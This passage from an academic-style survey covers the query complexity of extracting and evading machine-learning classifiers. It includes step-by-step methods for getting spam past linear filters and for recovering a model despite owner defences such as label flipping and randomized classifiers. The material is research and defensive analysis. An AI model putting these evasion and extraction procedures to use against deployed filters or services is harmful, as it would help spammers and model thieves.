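| One marked input among eight, or none | 9 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

In each row, the number of queries needed equals the larger of the counting bound and ETD. This is not always true, but the two numbers together limit the query complexity from both sides. Hegedüs (1995), in *Generalized Teaching Dimensions and the Query Complexity of Learning*, proved that polynomially many membership queries are enough to learn a class exactly when a close variant of ETD is polynomial. A simple version of the bounds, for a class of N functions, is

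max(ETD, log₂ N) ≤ q ≤ ETD × log₂ N.

For the lower bound, the owner answers as the hardest h would. Until the attacker's queries form a specifying set for h, at least two functions in the class fit all the answers, so the attacker cannot tell which one is right. For the upper bound, the attacker can use the following method:

1. Take a majority vote of the remaining candidates on every input. The votes give a labelling h, which may not belong to the class.
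2. Query every input in a smallest specifying set for h. This takes at most ETD queries.
3. If all the answers match h, at most one candidate is left and the attack is over.
4. If an answer differs from h, the majority was wrong on that input, so at least half of the candidates are eliminated. Return to step 1.

The attacker can halve the N candidates at most log₂ N times, which gives the upper bound. If the hidden model marks exactly one of eight inputs, most candidates answer no on every input, and a single round of seven queries is enough to identify the model.

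Bshouty proves an upper bound smaller by a factor of roughly log₂ ETD. Here the attacker uses the vote only when no single query is sure to eliminate a reasonable share of the candidates. The vote is then lopsided on every input, so an answer that contradicts it eliminates nearly all the candidates instead of half. Bshouty also gives some classes, credited to Moshkov, for which every attack needs as many queries as this bound, up to a constant factor.

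For many familiar classes, the ordinary teaching dimension is enough to decide whether polynomially many queries suffice. *A New Abstract Combinatorial Dimension* attributes this result to Hellerstein and colleagues. The result applies to projection-closed classes, such as halfspaces, in which fixing a feature's value always produces another function in the class. Fixing x₂ = 1 in the four-feature rule above produces a function that rejects everything, and teaching that function requires every input.

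*How many queries are needed to learn?* (Hellerstein et al., 1996) characterises the classes that a learner can identify with polynomially many queries when it also has equivalence queries. Roughly, these are the classes where, for any labelling outside the class, the labels on a small set of inputs, called a certificate, prove that no function in the class matches it. The learner can again take a majority vote. If the vote is a function in the class, the learner submits it as an equivalence query. Otherwise, the learner queries the inputs in its certificate.

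Oddly, adding the function that always returns no to the class can make learning easier. If the class includes this function, the learner can propose it, and any counterexample is the marked input. If the class excludes it, the learner cannot propose it, and Angluin's argument shows that N − 1 queries may be necessary even with equivalence queries.

None of these bounds identifies which queries the attacker should make. Bshouty notes that finding the smallest possible number of queries is NP-complete, even with a full list of the inputs and candidates. However, an attacker who always queries the input that splits the remaining candidates most evenly needs at most ln N times as many queries as the best attack. If the best attack takes k queries, some input must eliminate at least 1/k of the candidates whichever label comes back. Otherwise, an owner who always gave the label predicted by most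 of the remaining candidates could leave more than one candidate after k queries. Choosing queries this way requires a list of all the candidates, which is impossible to store for halfspaces over 30 yes/no features.

### Evading a model without recovering it

A spammer needs only a message that gets through the filter and still sells the product, not a copy of the filter. Lowd and Meek describe this goal using an ideal message, which the filter blocks, and a cost for each change to it. The minimum cost is the lowest cost of any version the filter lets through.

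With yes/no features for the words, recovering a linear filter exactly can take 2ⁿ − 1 queries, and it is NP-complete even to decide whether one word matters. Yet if every changed word costs the same, Lowd and Meek can find a message within twice the minimum cost using polynomially many queries. The attacker starts with any message that the filter accepts and lists the words that differ from the ideal one:

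1. Undo one change and query the result. If the message still gets through, keep it.
2. Replace two changes with a single new one. If the message still gets through, keep it.
3. Stop when neither kind of step works.

Suppose the ideal message has a spam score of 10 and the filter blocks anything above 4, so the changes must lower the score by at least 6. The available changes lower it by 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, 1 and 1. The attacker's first accepted message uses changes worth 2, 2, 1 and 1. Replacing the two 1s with the third 2 leaves three changes that still total 6. Undoing any one of them would reduce the total to 4, and replacing any two with a 3 would reduce it to 5, so the search stops. The best message needs only the two 3s, so the attacker's message uses 1.5 times the minimum number of changes.

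The search cannot stop at more than twice the minimum. Suppose the best message makes m changes, and the attacker's message makes more than 2m. Let u be the amount by which the score must fall. The best message's strongest change must then be worth at least u/m. Because the attacker cannot undo any change, leaving one out makes the rest worth less than u. At least 2m changes remain. They contain m separate pairs, so at least one pair is worth less than u/m. Replacing this pair with the best message's strongest change would work, so the search would have continued. (The full proof first sets aside any changes that the two messages share.)

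Every successful step reduces the cost by one, and the attacker tries at most about n³ replacements before each success or before stopping. The total is therefore on the order of n⁴ queries. For 23,000 words that is about 3 × 10¹⁷, but filters trained on real email took far fewer. Lowd and Meek trained two linear filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages and ran a version of the search that skips unnecessary queries 1,000 times in each setting:

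| Filter | Words the attacker could change | Median queries | Most queries | Median cost relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 | 261,000 | 6.5 million | 1.14 |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 | 119,000 | 646,000 | 1.17 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 most common | 25,000 | 656,000 | 1.11 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 most common | 10,000 | 95,000 | 1.11 |

The cost never exceeded 1.5 times the minimum. These figures exclude runs in which the attacker could find no word that changed the label (16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% against maximum entropy). Lowd and Meek expected that a real spammer could usually overcome this problem by changing the subject line or starting from different emails.

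Evading a model is not always easier than recovering it. Lowd and Meek give the example of a filter that lets through only two messages. An attacker who already has the less useful one may have to test other messages one by one to find the more useful one.

### Classifiers with one convex class

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended evasion to classifiers that block or accept a convex set. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A halfspace is convex, and so is the region outside it. Some anomaly detectors accept everything inside a ball around normal behaviour, so their accepted set is convex but their blocked set is not. The number of queries needed to recover a general convex set can grow exponentially with the number of features, D.

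Suppose the blocked set is convex, and the cost of an input is the sum of the absolute changes to its features from the attacker's ideal input. With D features, the inputs that cost at most C form a diamond with 2D corners, each of which changes one feature by C. If the owner blocks all the corners, convexity means the whole diamond is blocked, so the minimum cost is above C. If the owner allows any corner, the attacker has an input that costs C. The attacker can therefore find the minimum cost by bisection on C, with at most 2D queries per step.

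Suppose a detector uses 64 features, and the attacker knows that the minimum cost is between 1 and 1,000. Ten bisection steps on a logarithmic scale bring the attacker within 1% of the minimum, using at most 10 × 128 = 1,280 queries. With D features and L steps, a better order of queries reduces the total from the order of LD to the order of L + √L·D, although the guaranteed maximum in this example is still 1,162 queries. Any method needs at least as many queries as the larger of D and L to guarantee success. The attacker learns almost nothing about the rest of the boundary.

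If the accepted set is the convex one, its closest point to the ideal input may lie on a face of the diamond, where checking the corners would miss it. Nelson and colleagues instead draw random points from the accepted set with a random walk, then repeatedly cut away the part of the set farther from the ideal input. This takes on the order of D⁵ queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 64 features, D⁵ is about a billion, so an attack with a polynomial bound may still be impractical.

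How the attacker measures distance from the ideal input can also make evasion exponentially hard. Suppose the blocked set is convex and the attacker uses straight-line distance. With D features, the attacker may then need at least α^((D−2)/2) queries to find an allowed input within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum distance, where α = (1 + ε)²/((1 + ε)² − 1). With 64 features, getting within 10% takes about 4 × 10²³ queries. The blocked set may be a ball with one thin slice missing, so finding the slice resembles the search for a marked input. A blocked query rules out only the slices that contain it, and in many dimensions each slice covers a tiny part of the ball.

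An attacker can avoid this difficulty with a halfspace by first recovering the weights and then moving straight towards the boundary. According to *Classifier Evasion*, by Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, recovery and evasion have the same query complexity for linear classifiers, but recovery is strictly harder for classifiers with one convex class. The paper lists as open problems whether the two tasks are equally hard for some family of classifiers between these two, and whether attackers can efficiently evade support vector machines with a known kernel.

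### Hard models and trained models

An attacker can rely on an upper bound, such as dimension coupling's 1,512 queries, whatever weights the owner's training produced. Most of the lower bounds are much less useful to the owner. The bounds for marked inputs, teaching dimension and straight-line evasion show only that some model in the class is hard to attack. *Classifier Evasion* argues that a lower bound on the number of queries needed for evasion is significant evidence of security, but this is true only if the owner's model is a hard one. A spam filter that lets through a tenth of random messages is easy to evade, because an attacker finds an accepted message after ten tries on average.

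Even filters trained on the same emails can take different numbers of queries to evade. Naive Bayes typically took more than twice as many as maximum entropy, and up to ten times as many in the worst runs. Lowd and Meek's explanation is that maximum entropy gave large weights to more words, so the attacker needed fewer changes and had fewer combinations to test. A worst-case bound for linear classifiers is the same for both filters.

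The counting bound for halfspaces is more informative because it holds for nearly all weight vectors if they are evenly spread over the sphere. But training does not spread them evenly, and an attacker with similar data may be able to guess the rough direction. If the attacker starts with a copy whose error is at most 0.1, the hidden vector lies in a cap about 1,000⁶³ times as large as the final one, so the lower bound falls from 842 queries to about 628.

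## When the power to invent inputs helps

Several of the attacks described so far send inputs that no customer would, such as an application with a debt of minus $5,000. If the owner accepts only natural inputs, meaning ones that real customers might send, the attacker has to choose queries from a pool of such inputs. This restriction adds almost no queries when the model is a single cutoff on a line, but it can add many when the model is a linear classifier with two features.

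### Points on a circle

*Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy* (Dasgupta, 2004) gives a short proof of this. Given n points on a circle, a straight line can separate any one of them from the others. If the owner's rule approves one point or none, the attacker is again searching for a marked input and may need all n labels. Even an approximate copy, with error ε, takes on the order of 1/ε labels for some rules if real inputs are spread around the circle, the same as with random examples.

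The circle is hard because the labels of its points don't imply one another. If two inputs are on the same side of a straight boundary, so is everything between them, but no point on a circle lies between two others on it.

An attacker who can query inputs off the circle needs far fewer queries. Suppose there are 1,000 evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1, and the owner's rule approves exactly one. The attacker queries inputs a million units from the centre. At that distance the threshold has almost no effect, so the owner approves an input if its direction is within 90° of the weight vector. The two-feature bisection described earlier then narrows the weight vector's direction to an arc of 0.35° in ten queries. The approved point is the one closest to that direction. Neighbouring points are 0.36° apart, so at most two candidates are left, and the attacker queries both, for a total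 of 12 queries instead of up to 1,000.

Natural inputs work much better if neither label is rare. If the rule approves 100 neighbouring points out of the 1,000, querying every hundredth point finds one of them within ten queries, and bisecting to find both ends takes about 14 more. For a rule chosen at random from all the ways a line can split the points, Dasgupta shows that the expected number of labels grows only with log n. However, adding one dimension and one point is enough to build rules that are just as hard to learn but assign both labels equally often.

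### Any set of points

In *Point Location and Active Learning*, Hopkins, Kane and colleagues (2020) proved that invented inputs bring similar savings for any n points with d features. With probability at least 1 − δ, their algorithm labels all the points correctly using on the order of d log²(d) log(n/δ) queries. A halfspace can split n points in up to roughly nᵈ ways, so by the counting argument any method needs on the order of d log n queries. For 64 features and a million points, d log₂ n is about 1,280. The query bound for the best earlier algorithm had d² in place of d, and the bound for one from the 1990s had d⁵.

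The algorithm first measures how strongly the hidden rule responds to each of d perpendicular directions, relative to a reference input. This gives an estimated score for every point, and the sign of the score is the label. The estimate is reliable unless the point is close to the boundary. To deal with points near the boundary, Hopkins and colleagues use two ideas:

- Stretching the data in some directions, and adjusting the weights to match, changes no labels. They stretch it so that the points are spread about evenly over all directions.
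- After this, there is always some number k such that a fraction k/d of the points have large scores within a space of about k dimensions. Labelling those points takes only about k queries, ignoring logarithmic factors.

If k is small, the algorithm labels few points but also uses few queries. Labelling any fixed share of the points therefore takes about d queries, and repeating this on the remaining points gives the log n factor.

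The result also removes a weakness of geometric error, which can be tiny for a copy that is wrong about half of all real applicants. An attacker with a sample of unlabelled real inputs can label them all and fit a halfspace to get a copy that is accurate on real inputs, whatever their distribution. The sample can't be much smaller than one for ordinary learning, because invented queries reduce only the number of labels a learner needs. Freund, Seung and colleagues cite a proof by Eisenberg and Rivest that such queries do not reduce the number of random examples.

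### Doing without invented inputs

Researchers have looked for conditions under which a pool is enough. Many assume that the boundary passes through the origin and the data are evenly distributed, or that few inputs lie near the boundary. Black, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Actively Learning Halfspaces without Synthetic Data*, assume nothing about the data, but they do assume the learner knows that the weight vector points in one of D listed directions. Limiting the weight vector to a narrow range of directions would not help, because the points of the hard example can all lie on a short arc.

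The simplest case is a tree with one test, such as "approve if income is above a cutoff", where the attacker knows neither the feature nor the cutoff. With 50 features and a pool of a million applications, the attacker could sort the pool by each feature in turn and bisect. That takes about 20 queries per feature, or 1,000 in total, plus up to 50 more to decide between the resulting rules. But each application has a place in all 50 orderings, so one label can advance many searches at once. Black and colleagues choose queries so that a constant number of them either rules out a feature or discards a fixed share of the pool. For D features and n applications, the total is on the order of D + log n, here 50 + 20, and no method can improve on that by more than a constant factor.

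An attacker limited to a fixed pool of inputs may need many labels to recover even a decision tree with two tests. Suppose the pool consists of (1, −1), (2, −2) and so on up to (1000, −1000). The rule "x₁ is at least 7 and x₂ is at least −7" accepts only (7, −7), and a similar rule can single out any other input, so the attacker may need about 1,000 labels. An attacker who can invent inputs sets x₂ to 1,000, which always passes the second test, and finds the cutoff for x₁ by bisection in ten queries.

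### Rare labels in random data

These pools are worst cases, but *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma, 2025) shows that random data can be hard too. Each feature independently follows a bell curve, and the boundary lies away from the centre, so only a fraction p of inputs get the rarer label. For some halfspaces, an attacker with a pool of m random inputs needs on the order of d/(p log m) labels, ignoring smaller factors. With fewer, the copy's error exceeds p/2 with probability at least 2/3. That is poor, because a copy that always returns the common label has an error of only p.

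A learner that can invent inputs needs on the order of 1/p + d queries, again ignoring logarithmic factors. If a lender's model uses 100 features and approves one applicant in 1,000, then d/p is 100,000 and 1/p + d is 1,100. A larger pool barely helps, because bringing 100,000/log m down to 1,000 would require a pool of at least 10³⁰ inputs.

Random inputs with many features are almost perpendicular to one another, so the attacker learns very little from one approved application about which others the lender would approve. Finding each one in the pool therefore takes about 1/p queries, and the attacker must average roughly d of them to get a good estimate of the weight vector. An attacker who can invent inputs needs only one approved application. If the owner answers truthfully, the attacker can move from it towards a rejected one until reaching the boundary, then measure the weights there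 as Lowd and Meek did. The algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues is more elaborate because it also tolerates wrong labels. They note that a learner who already has a few random examples with the rare label can skip the initial search.

If the owner answers truthfully and accepts any number as input, the attacker can easily find even the first approval by querying inputs very far from the centre, as on the circle. Diakonikolas and colleagues point out that this method fails with the slightest noise, since wrong labels could cover all those distant inputs without affecting ordinary ones. They also cite a proof that if data are spread evenly over a ball and queries must stay inside it, finding the first rare label takes nearly 1/p queries. So an owner can force the attacker to make about 1/p queries by rejecting only extreme values. Forcing d/p queries requires a much stricter rule, because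 the owner must also reject invented inputs of ordinary size.

### Which classes gain

Wang and Dughmi compare three classes when the learner has to cope with any distribution of real inputs. The table shows how the number of labels grows as the permitted error ε shrinks:

| Class | Random examples | Pool | Invented inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff on a line | 1/ε | log(1/ε) | log(1/ε) |
| Halfspace in the plane | 1/ε | 1/ε | log(1/ε) |
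| Interval on a line | 1/ε | 1/ε | 1/ε |

An interval rule approves scores between two cutoffs. If the cutoffs are very close together, nearly every query falls outside the interval and gets a no, and the attacker has no other kind of input to try. In the plane, the attacker can query points off the circle, in a region where half of all inputs get a yes.

A class can be learned from a pool with only log(1/ε) labels exactly when its star number is finite. The star number is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains some function and, for each input, another function that differs from it only on that input among these inputs. It is infinite for both intervals and halfspaces in the plane, so it cannot be used to tell which of them benefits from invented inputs.

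Wang and Dughmi tried to adapt the related idea of teaching dimension by letting the teacher invent inputs too. This separates halfspaces from intervals, but they found a class of functions with four linear pieces that a teacher can teach with at most two examples, while any learner needs polynomially many queries in 1/ε. The teacher needs so few examples because, as with a marked input, it already knows which inputs to show.

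They now conjecture that a class can be learned quickly from invented inputs exactly when a constant number of queries can always halve the number of ways the remaining candidates label a sample. Small classes show why this is hard to prove. Suppose each of about 21 million models is described by one of 20 groups and a 20-bit code within that group. The attacker can identify the model with 40 queries by asking about each group in turn and then about each bit of the code. But each early query rules out only one group, so eliminating half of the candidates can take ten queries. It is unknown whether an infinite class can behave like this.

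### Automata and secret keys

These results concern the number of labels needed and mostly leave out computing time. For finite automata, being able to choose the strings also makes the computation feasible. L* recovers automata quickly with membership queries, even if random tests replace the equivalence queries. Learning them from random examples alone appears to be infeasible. Kearns and Valiant, in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (1994), proved that a fast algorithm for doing so would break RSA, a widely used encryption system.

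In RSA, anyone can encrypt a message with a public key, but decrypting it requires the secret key. A toy version has the public numbers 33 and 3 and the secret number 7. To encrypt the message 4, the sender computes 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 31. The receiver computes 31⁷, divides again by 33 and gets the remainder 4, which is the original message.

An eavesdropper can't decrypt other people's RSA messages, but she can encrypt as many messages of her own as she likes. Each one gives her a labelled example, where the input is the encrypted message and the label is whether the original was odd or even. If a learning algorithm could use these examples to predict the labels of new encrypted messages even slightly better than chance, then by a known theorem it could be used to break RSA.

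Kearns and Valiant made the hidden function as simple as possible by moving part of the calculation into the input. Each example also includes the remainders obtained by repeated squaring, here 31, 4, 16 and so on, which anyone can compute. Since the secret key is 7 = 1 + 2 + 4, the function only has to multiply the first three, which gives 1,984, and take the remainder, which is 4. A fairly small logical formula can do this for keys of any size, and an earlier result shows that learning small automata is at least as hard as learning such formulas. The proof applies whatever form the copy takes.

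L* does not break RSA, because an eavesdropper would need the automaton's answers to strings she chooses, and only someone with the secret key can supply those answers. Kearns and Valiant conclude that membership queries make a learner more powerful.

The benefit of inventing inputs depends on being able to use unnatural ones. An automaton has very little memory, so the reduction gives it many copies of the same input in a row. It cannot check that the copies match, so it also returns answers for strings in which they differ. In *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* (first published in 1991), Angluin and Kharitonov point out that, under similar cryptographic assumptions, automata become hard to learn even with membership queries if the learner may only ask about strings from a restricted set. For some automata, an owner can therefore remove everything L* gains from its queries by answering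 only well-formed inputs.

### Classes that stay hard

For some other classes, Angluin and Kharitonov show that membership queries don't make learning feasible even if the learner can ask about any string. Their argument uses encryption that remains secure when a codebreaker can have other messages decrypted before attacking the one that matters. Suppose a fast learner existed for a class that contains the decryption function. The codebreaker could then use it as follows:

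1. When the learner wants a random labelled example, encrypt a random bit with the public key.
2. When the learner makes a membership query, have that string decrypted and pass on the answer.
3. When the learner is ready to make a prediction, give it the message to be broken and use its prediction.

If the learner is right three quarters of the time, so is the codebreaker, which means the encryption is not secure. Therefore, if secure encryption of this kind exists, no class that can express decryption is efficiently learnable, with or without membership queries. Such classes include general logical formulas, context-free grammars and intersections of several automata. An intersection accepts a string only if every automaton in it does. Each automaton can check one position across all the copies, so the intersection rejects every malformed string and the learner gains no information from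 querying them.

The list also includes threshold circuits of a fixed depth, which Kearns and Valiant describe as simplified neural networks, so no efficient attack can work on every network of this kind. This is consistent with the successful attacks on trained networks, because there is no reason to expect a network trained to read digits to contain a cipher.

The same paper has another argument, based on digital signatures, for simple formulas such as an "or" of several "and" conditions. A signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, but anyone can verify. Angluin and Kharitonov replace each formula with a longer one that returns yes only if the original would and the input includes a valid signature and a record of the steps that verify it. The learner already knows that a query without a valid signature will get a no. To learn anything new,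 it would have to forge a signature for an input it hasn't seen, so membership queries don't help with the longer formulas. So if suitable signatures exist, formulas of this kind either can be learned from random examples, at least when they and the data distribution are not too complex, or cannot be learned even with queries.

A model owner could in principle prevent an attacker from querying the model with invented inputs. For example, if a lender processed only applications signed by a credit bureau, an attacker could submit real applications but not invented ones.

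### When the assumptions fail

Most of these results assume that the hidden model belongs to the hypothesis class. In agnostic learning, the labels may follow any pattern, and the learner must predict them almost as well as the best function in the class. An attacker who fits a halfspace to a decision tree is doing agnostic learning.

Feldman (2009), in *On The Power of Membership Queries in Agnostic Learning*, proved that if an agnostic learner must succeed for every distribution of inputs, any class that is learnable with membership queries is also learnable without them. Labels on invented inputs are useful because the same simple rule also labels natural inputs. Without such a rule, the owner's labels on invented inputs could be random and reveal nothing about the natural ones.

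Queries can help even when the distribution of inputs is known. Feldman constructed a class that is learnable with queries when all strings of n bits are equally likely, but hard to learn from random examples if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse). Lange and Qiao (2025) give more natural examples in *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning*. If a function depends on only k of n yes/no features, learning it with queries takes 2^O(k) times a polynomial in n steps. The known methods for random examples take about n^k steps, up to a constant factor in the exponent. If five of 1,000 features matter, 2^k is 32 and n^k is 10¹⁵. There is a similar gap for decision trees, which can be learned with queries using algorithms like Kushilevitz and Mansour's.

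But those algorithms assume that all combinations of bits are equally likely, and an attacker may want to know whether real inputs fit that assumption well enough for the copy to be good. A testable learner checks this. It may return no copy if the data don't seem to fit, but any copy it does return must be nearly as good as the best in the class. Lange and Qiao prove that this requirement cancels most of the benefit of queries. If a testable learner with queries runs in time t, some agnostic learner without queries runs in time polynomial in t for the same distribution.

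Their proof turns the testable learner into a detector that tells whether the labels in a sample follow a rule from the class or are pure noise. The basic version, for evenly distributed inputs and rules that return yes half the time, works like this:

1. Give every possible input a random label, and use these labels to answer the learner's queries.
2. Keep only the sample's examples whose real label happens to match the random one, and give them to the learner.
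3. If the real labels are noise, the remaining inputs are still evenly distributed, so the learner has to return a copy, and that copy is wrong about half the time.
4. If the real labels follow a rule, the learner either returns an accurate copy or refuses because the remaining inputs are unevenly distributed. Either result gives the rule away.

The detector never needs the owner's answers to invented inputs, and earlier work shows how to build an agnostic learner from such a detector. The theorem is about computing time, so it does not rule out invented inputs reducing the number of labels needed.

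### Queries from fairness auditors

Regulators may also need to query a model, for example to check whether a lender approves men and women at different rates. They can reconstruct the model and inspect the copy, but this exposes the owner to extraction. In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) instead have the auditor choose inputs from a pool and ask questions that compare members of different groups. They prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a limited number of these questions can identify every candidate model.

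This is weak protection by itself, because finding the smallest set of ordinary membership queries is also NP-complete, yet choosing each query greedily comes reasonably close to the minimum. The experiments are more reassuring for owners, because the auditor obtained accurate fairness estimates while several different models still fitted all the answers. An attacker in that situation would need further queries to tell the models apart, and more computing power would not help.

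### Images that people could not label

The best-known practical failure of invented inputs had to do with the labeller. Around 1990, Baum and Lang, in *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries*, tested Baum's query algorithm on artificial networks, where a computer supplied the labels, and it learned complicated functions. The usual training on random examples, which they ran for comparison, got stuck at about 90% accuracy after 150 hours of computing on networks with 100 inputs and 50 hidden units, or 200 inputs and 30 hidden units.

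In 1992 Baum and Lang tried to use a query-learning algorithm to recognise handwritten digits, with people answering the queries. The algorithm searches for the boundary between two classes, so it typically generated images such as a blur halfway between a 5 and a 7. People could not label these reliably, and the attempt failed. Dasgupta later gave such "bewildering" queries as one reason to study learning from pools of existing unlabelled examples instead.

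A prediction service labels even a blurred image, and that label is useful to an attacker. Baum and Lang wanted to learn which digit an image shows, and a blurred image may have no correct answer. An attacker wants to learn what the owner's model returns, so any label it returns is correct by definition. Labels for images near the model's decision boundary reveal the most about where the boundary lies. Unless the owner filters out unusual inputs or alters the answers, the images that the human labellers could not classify are among the best queries an attacker can send.

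## When the model owner alters the answers

A single false label makes plain bisection fail, so an owner might try to stop extraction by occasionally giving false answers. The owner has to weigh the harm this does to honest customers against the extra queries it forces the attacker to make.

### Flipping labels at random

The simplest defence flips each label with the same probability ρ. If ρ is below one half, the true label is still the more likely answer, so an attacker can usually recover it by sending the same input many times and taking the majority answer. Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that majority voting makes any query-synthesis learner resistant to such flips.

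1. Whenever the learner requests a label, the attacker sends the input r times and passes on the most common answer.
2. On average, a fraction 1 − ρ of the r answers is true. The majority is wrong only if this fraction drops to one half or less, and by a standard inequality, the Chernoff bound, the probability of that is at most e^(−r(1−2ρ)²/8).
3. The attacker sets r = 8/(1−2ρ)² × ln(q/δ), which makes this probability δ/q.
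4. Across all q labels, the probability of even one wrong majority is then at most δ. The learner's own risk adds another δ, so the attack succeeds with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

The total is 8/(1−2ρ)² × q ln(q/δ) queries. Take the attack on the 64-feature digit classifier, which reached an error of 0.0001 with 900 truthful answers, and suppose the owner now gives a false label 40% of the time. For δ = 0.01:

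- 8/(1 − 0.8)² = 200
- ln(900/0.01) ≈ 11.41, so each input needs 2,282 repetitions
- 900 × 2,282 ≈ 2.05 million queries

Those queries would cost $205 at Amazon's 2019 price. A sharper inequality replaces the 8 with a 2, which lowers the number of queries to about 514,000.

The proof assumes that the owner decides afresh each time whether to flip an answer. If the owner instead stores past answers and always returns the same label for the same input, the attacker learns nothing new by repeating a query. But if the boundary passes through the origin, the attacker can query the input multiplied by 2, 3 and so on, since each multiple is a new input with the same true label.

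With many classes, voting can work even if most answers are false. If the owner returns the true class 30% of the time and otherwise picks one of nine others at random, each false class comes up less than 8% of the time.

### Keeping every direction in play

Majority voting uses so many queries because the attacker has to be almost certain of each label before moving on. Dimension coupling, with its series of searches on circles, avoids this. Instead of discarding half of the arc after each answer, Chen and colleagues keep a probability for every direction on the circle:

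1. Start with all directions equally likely.
2. Find the line through the centre that has half of the total probability on each side, and query an input perpendicular to it.
3. If the answer is yes, multiply the probability density on the input's side of the line by 2(1 − ρ) and the density on the other side by 2ρ. If the answer is no, swap the two factors.
4. After a fixed number of answers, return the direction with the highest density.

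If ρ is zero, the factors are 2 and 0, which is plain bisection. If ρ is 0.4, they are 1.2 and 0.8.

In the earlier two-feature example, the hidden weight vector points at 53.13°. The first two queries, (1, 0) and (0, 1), both get a truthful yes, so the directions from 0° to 90° have a total probability of 0.25 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 36%. The third query separates the directions just above 45° from those just below. If the owner falsely answers no, the probability of the arc from 45° to 90°, which contains the true direction, drops from 18% to 14.4%. Plain bisection would have eliminated this arc permanently, but here later truthful answers can raise its probability again.

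When 40% of labels are false, each truthful answer multiplies the density at the true direction by 1.2, and each false one multiplies it by 0.8. The base-2 logarithm of the density therefore rises by an average of 0.6 log₂ 1.2 + 0.4 log₂ 0.8 ≈ 0.029 per query, compared with 1 if all answers are true. By Shannon's theory of noisy channels, no attacker can learn more than 0.029 bits from such a label. This raises the counting bound for this halfspace from 842 truthful answers to about 29,000 noisy ones.

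Chandrasekaran and colleagues ran dimension coupling at this noise level and needed 36,546 queries, or $3.65. That is about a quarter more than the lower bound and one fifty-sixth of the 2.05 million queries that majority voting needs. The program again stopped once it was close enough to the true answer. Without that check, just under 80,000 queries are enough for a 99% chance of success, by Chen and colleagues' theorem. The attacker needs to know ρ, but can easily estimate it by repeating one input and counting how often the rarer label comes up.

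Chen and colleagues also compared their method with repeated querying on 1,000 features. For the same number of queries, their method's error was about ten times smaller when the owner flipped very few labels and about a thousand times smaller when the owner flipped 20% of them. The ellipsoid method failed even with little noise, because a false label can exclude the true weight vector from the version space.

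Constant flips therefore give the owner little protection for the damage they do to the service. A service that is wrong 40% of the time is nearly worthless, yet the attacker's bill rises only from nine cents to $3.65. Flipping one label in ten less than doubles the minimum number of queries.

### Comparing defences at the same cost to customers

Wang, Yang and Ding (2025) reach a similar conclusion about attackers who send random inputs. They measure a defence by its utility loss and its privacy level. Utility loss is the average error in the answers that honest customers receive. Privacy level is the expected error of the best available attack after n queries, against the model in the class that is hardest to copy. They compare only defences with equal utility loss, because an owner could always protect a model by returning pure noise.

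For linear classifiers, the privacy level provably falls in proportion to 1/n when the owner answers truthfully. If the owner instead flips labels independently with any fixed probability below one half, the rate stays the same and only the constant changes.

Moving the whole decision boundary by a fixed amount does better on this measure, because the copy's error stays about as large as the customers' error however many queries the attacker sends. But this is less useful to an owner than it sounds, because the attacker can still copy the shifted classifier that customers are paying for, and that copy can compete with the service on equal terms.

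An attacker can also undo many such shifts. In the theorem, every true boundary passes through the origin. An attacker who knows this can fit a boundary without that restriction, then slide it back to the origin without turning it. The theorem still holds because it concerns the model that is hardest to recover, and some classifiers reject so few inputs that the shifted version accepts everything, which leaves no boundary to slide back.

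### Coin flips near the boundary

Majority voting works against any defence that returns a false label with probability clearly below one half for every input. To defeat majority voting, an owner has to let this probability approach one half for some inputs. Inputs near the decision boundary are the obvious candidates, because few honest customers may notice false labels there.

In *Adding Robustness to Support Vector Machines Against Adversarial Reverse Engineering*, Alabdulmohsin, Gao and Zhang (2014) proposed a defence in which the owner trains a bell-shaped distribution of linear classifiers instead of a single one, so that any classifier drawn from it predicts well. For each query, the owner draws a new classifier and returns its label. Nearly all of these classifiers give the same label to a point far from the boundary, but close to the boundary about half give a positive label and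 half a negative one.

Suppose the weight vectors vary around the true one with a standard deviation of σ in every direction. For an input of length 1 at a distance t from the true boundary, the probability of a false label is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t/σ. For σ = 0.1, majority voting with the earlier values of q and δ would need the following numbers of repetitions:

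| Distance from the boundary | Probability of a false label | Repetitions for one reliable label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1% | 92 |
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 196 |
| 0.01 | 46.0% | 14,400 |
| 0.001 | 49.6% | 1.4 million |
| 0.0001 | 49.96% | 143 million |

This defeats the efficient learners because both the ellipsoid method and dimension coupling query inputs that are perpendicular, or nearly so, to their current estimate of the weight vector. If the estimate is off by 0.01, such an input lies within about 0.01 of the true boundary. As the estimate improves, the queries move closer to the boundary and the answers become closer to random.

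Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested this by generating inputs with dimension coupling and labelling each one with 1,000 classifiers drawn from the owner's distribution. On average, about half the labels were false, sometimes slightly more. When more than half are false, repeating the query only makes the attacker more confident of the wrong label. Neither majority voting nor dimension coupling could recover the classifier.

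Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tested the defence on 15 datasets against pool-based learners. They report that the copies' errors were typically ten times as large as when the owner used one fixed classifier, with or without independent noise added to its scores, and that the defence caused no notable loss of accuracy.

However, average accuracy does not reflect the practical problem that a lender could approve a borderline loan applicant one day and reject the same application the next. An applicant who should be rejected but has a 40% chance of approval each time has a 92% chance of being approved at least once in five applications.

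### Averaging the labels of random inputs

The defence protects only the region near the boundary, so an attacker can learn from inputs elsewhere. Chandrasekaran and colleagues give a very simple attack:

1. Draw m inputs uniformly at random from the unit sphere and query each one once.
2. Multiply each input by its label, +1 or −1.
3. Average the results and rescale the average to length 1. This is the copy's weight vector.

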